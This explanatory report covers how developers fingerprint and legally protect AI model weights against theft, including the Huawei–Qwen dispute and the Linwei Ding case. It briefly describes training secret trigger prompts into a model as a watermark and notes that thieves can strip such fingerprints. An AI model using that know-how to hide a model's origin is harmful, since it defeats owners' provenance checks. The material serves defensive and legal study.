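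A developer can mark the weights themselves by training the model to give a particular unexpected reply to a secret prompt. If an unrelated model would give the chosen reply 1% of the time, the chance of it matching on five independent prompts is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But a prompt loses much of its value once the developer reveals it in a dispute, so the developer needs a large supply. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) reports putting 24,576 such marks into Llama 3.1 8B without making the model less useful. The marks persisted after standard fine-tuning. A developer that gives copies to several customers could put different marks in each, which would help trace a leak like Miqu to its source.

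*EverTracer* marks a model by training it on ordinary text. The developer later checks whether a suspect model assigns that text a higher probability than expected. This mark is harder to notice than one that produces strange replies, but the developer needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to words, which many commercial services do not provide.

A fingerprint that survives further training may still fail against a thief who knows about fingerprints and tries to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that such a thief could defeat ten recently proposed methods while keeping the model useful. Failing to find a fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't stolen, though a match on several secret prompts is still strong evidence of a connection.

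### False accusations

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when a developer checks many models. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, one of which is a copy, and the test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. The developer would expect about ten false matches and at most one true match, so any given match has at most about a one in 11 chance of being the copy. With an error rate of one in 100,000, the developer would expect about 0.01 false matches. Before accusing anyone, the developer should run the test on unrelated models of similar size and design, and confirm any match with a different method.

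A dispute in July 2025 shows why the choice of method matters. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), publishing as Honest AGI Community, claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. They suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights. Their fingerprint measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, then compares models by how this spread changes from the first layer to the last.

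Huawei's research laboratory denied the claim. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The fingerprint reduces billions of weights to one number per matrix, and independently trained models may follow similar trends from layer to layer. A high correlation between those trends is therefore weaker evidence than a close match between the weights themselves. The accusation might still be correct, but Yoon and colleagues did not prove it with this measure. Even proof of copying would not have shown theft in the sense used here, because Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that allows others to modify and reuse it. The remaining questions would be whether Huawei had credited Alibaba and described its model's origin honestly.

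### Trade-secret law

A developer that can link a suspect model to its own still needs a legal claim. Trade-secret law fits secret weights best because it protects valuable information that the owner keeps confidential, regardless of who or what created it.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must show that the information gains economic value from being secret, that others do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means, and that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The owner must also show that the defendant wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed the secret. A buyer of a stolen model is liable only if they knew or had reason to know about the theft.

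An error about these requirements overturned the judgment in *Comet Technologies v. XP Power*, a 2026 appeal. According to the National Law Review's *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error*, a jury had awarded Comet $20 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages after three engineers allegedly took thousands of files to a competitor. The trial judge added more than $17 million in legal fees and a permanent ban on using the secrets. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily obtainable, when the law requires the owner to prove that it was not. Proving this should be easier for weights than for many business secrets, since nobody can work out billions of exact numbers from public information.

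The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses a similar definition, including reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Each member country applies it through its own laws. The courts' main powers are as follows:

| Remedy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Orders about use | Ban on using or disclosing the secret | The same, and orders to destroy or return files that contain it |
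| Urgent seizure | Possible without warning the defendant, in extraordinary circumstances | Possible for goods suspected of benefiting from the secret |
| Compensation | The owner's loss and the thief's gain, or a reasonable royalty | Similar, and possibly compensation for non-financial harm |
| Extra damages | Up to twice the compensation on top, for wilful and malicious theft | The directive does not provide for them |

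Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect. Encryption, short access lists, two-person approval and access logs make theft harder, and they are also evidence that the owner treated the weights as secret. The logs may matter even more than the fingerprint because they can connect the copy to a person and help prove that person obtained it wrongfully, while a fingerprint only connects two models.

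An owner can use both kinds of fingerprint in court. The owner may use suspicious answers to justify a lawsuit, then ask the judge to let an independent expert inspect the suspect's weights. American courts have broad powers to order such disclosure, while courts in many EU countries have narrower ones.

Because this protection depends on secrecy, the owner may lose it if a thief publishes the weights and they become generally accessible. The owner can still sue the thief.

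### Hacking laws, contracts and copyright

Laws against hacking apply whether or not the stolen data was a trade secret. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. An owner with at least $5,000 in losses within a year may also be able to sue. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member countries to punish intentional, unauthorised access that breaks through a security measure, except in minor cases.

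These laws apply clearly to an outsider who breaks into a serving host, but less clearly to its administrator. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to reach. An administrator who is allowed to read all of a machine's memory might therefore fall outside this part of the law. Owners have a stronger case if they separate roles and restrict access, because the weights are then off limits to more people.

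Contracts help fill this gap. An employee, contractor or cloud company can promise to keep the weights confidential, and the owner can sue if they break it. The owner can also forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competitor. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it does not help against an unknown intruder.

It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. People choose the training data and design the training process, but an automatic calculation sets each weight. A developer could argue that the human choices are enough to establish authorship, while a defendant could liken the weights to machine output. EU law raises a similar problem because copyright there protects an author's own intellectual creation. The EU also protects databases that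 required a substantial investment, but a model's weights may not count as a database because they have little meaning individually. Copyright more clearly protects serving code written by people, which a thief may have copied along with the weights.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

In the best-known criminal case over stolen AI secrets, a Google engineer took confidential documents rather than model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

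The documents described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. They could help an engineer build a similar data centre, but that would take years of work and a lot of money, whereas stolen weights are usable as soon as the thief has suitable hardware and software. At an assumed 100 KB a page, the 2,000 pages would also take up only 0.2 GB, about one five-thousandth of the size of the 1,050 GB model in earlier examples.

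The two sides disagreed about whether the documents were trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* stated that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its information. At trial, the defence argued that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The jury nevertheless found Ding guilty in January 2026.

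The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each with a maximum of 15. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that, of the two crimes, only economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit one.

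In August, Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions but found enough evidence for the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerns what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he copied the files. Some of the prosecution's most direct evidence came later, when Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023 and wrote that he planned to help China develop its computing infrastructure.

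On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, far below the maximum terms in the law, and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

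Both sides are appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants to restore the espionage convictions.

### Sanctions when the thief is abroad

Lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thief or the company that benefits is outside the reach of American courts, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out. In February 2026, the US government first used a law that allows economic sanctions for trade-secret theft. The sanctions can freeze assets in the United States and restrict access to banks, even if no court has convicted the company.

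On 19 October, the State Department used this power against Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four others. It said one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures.
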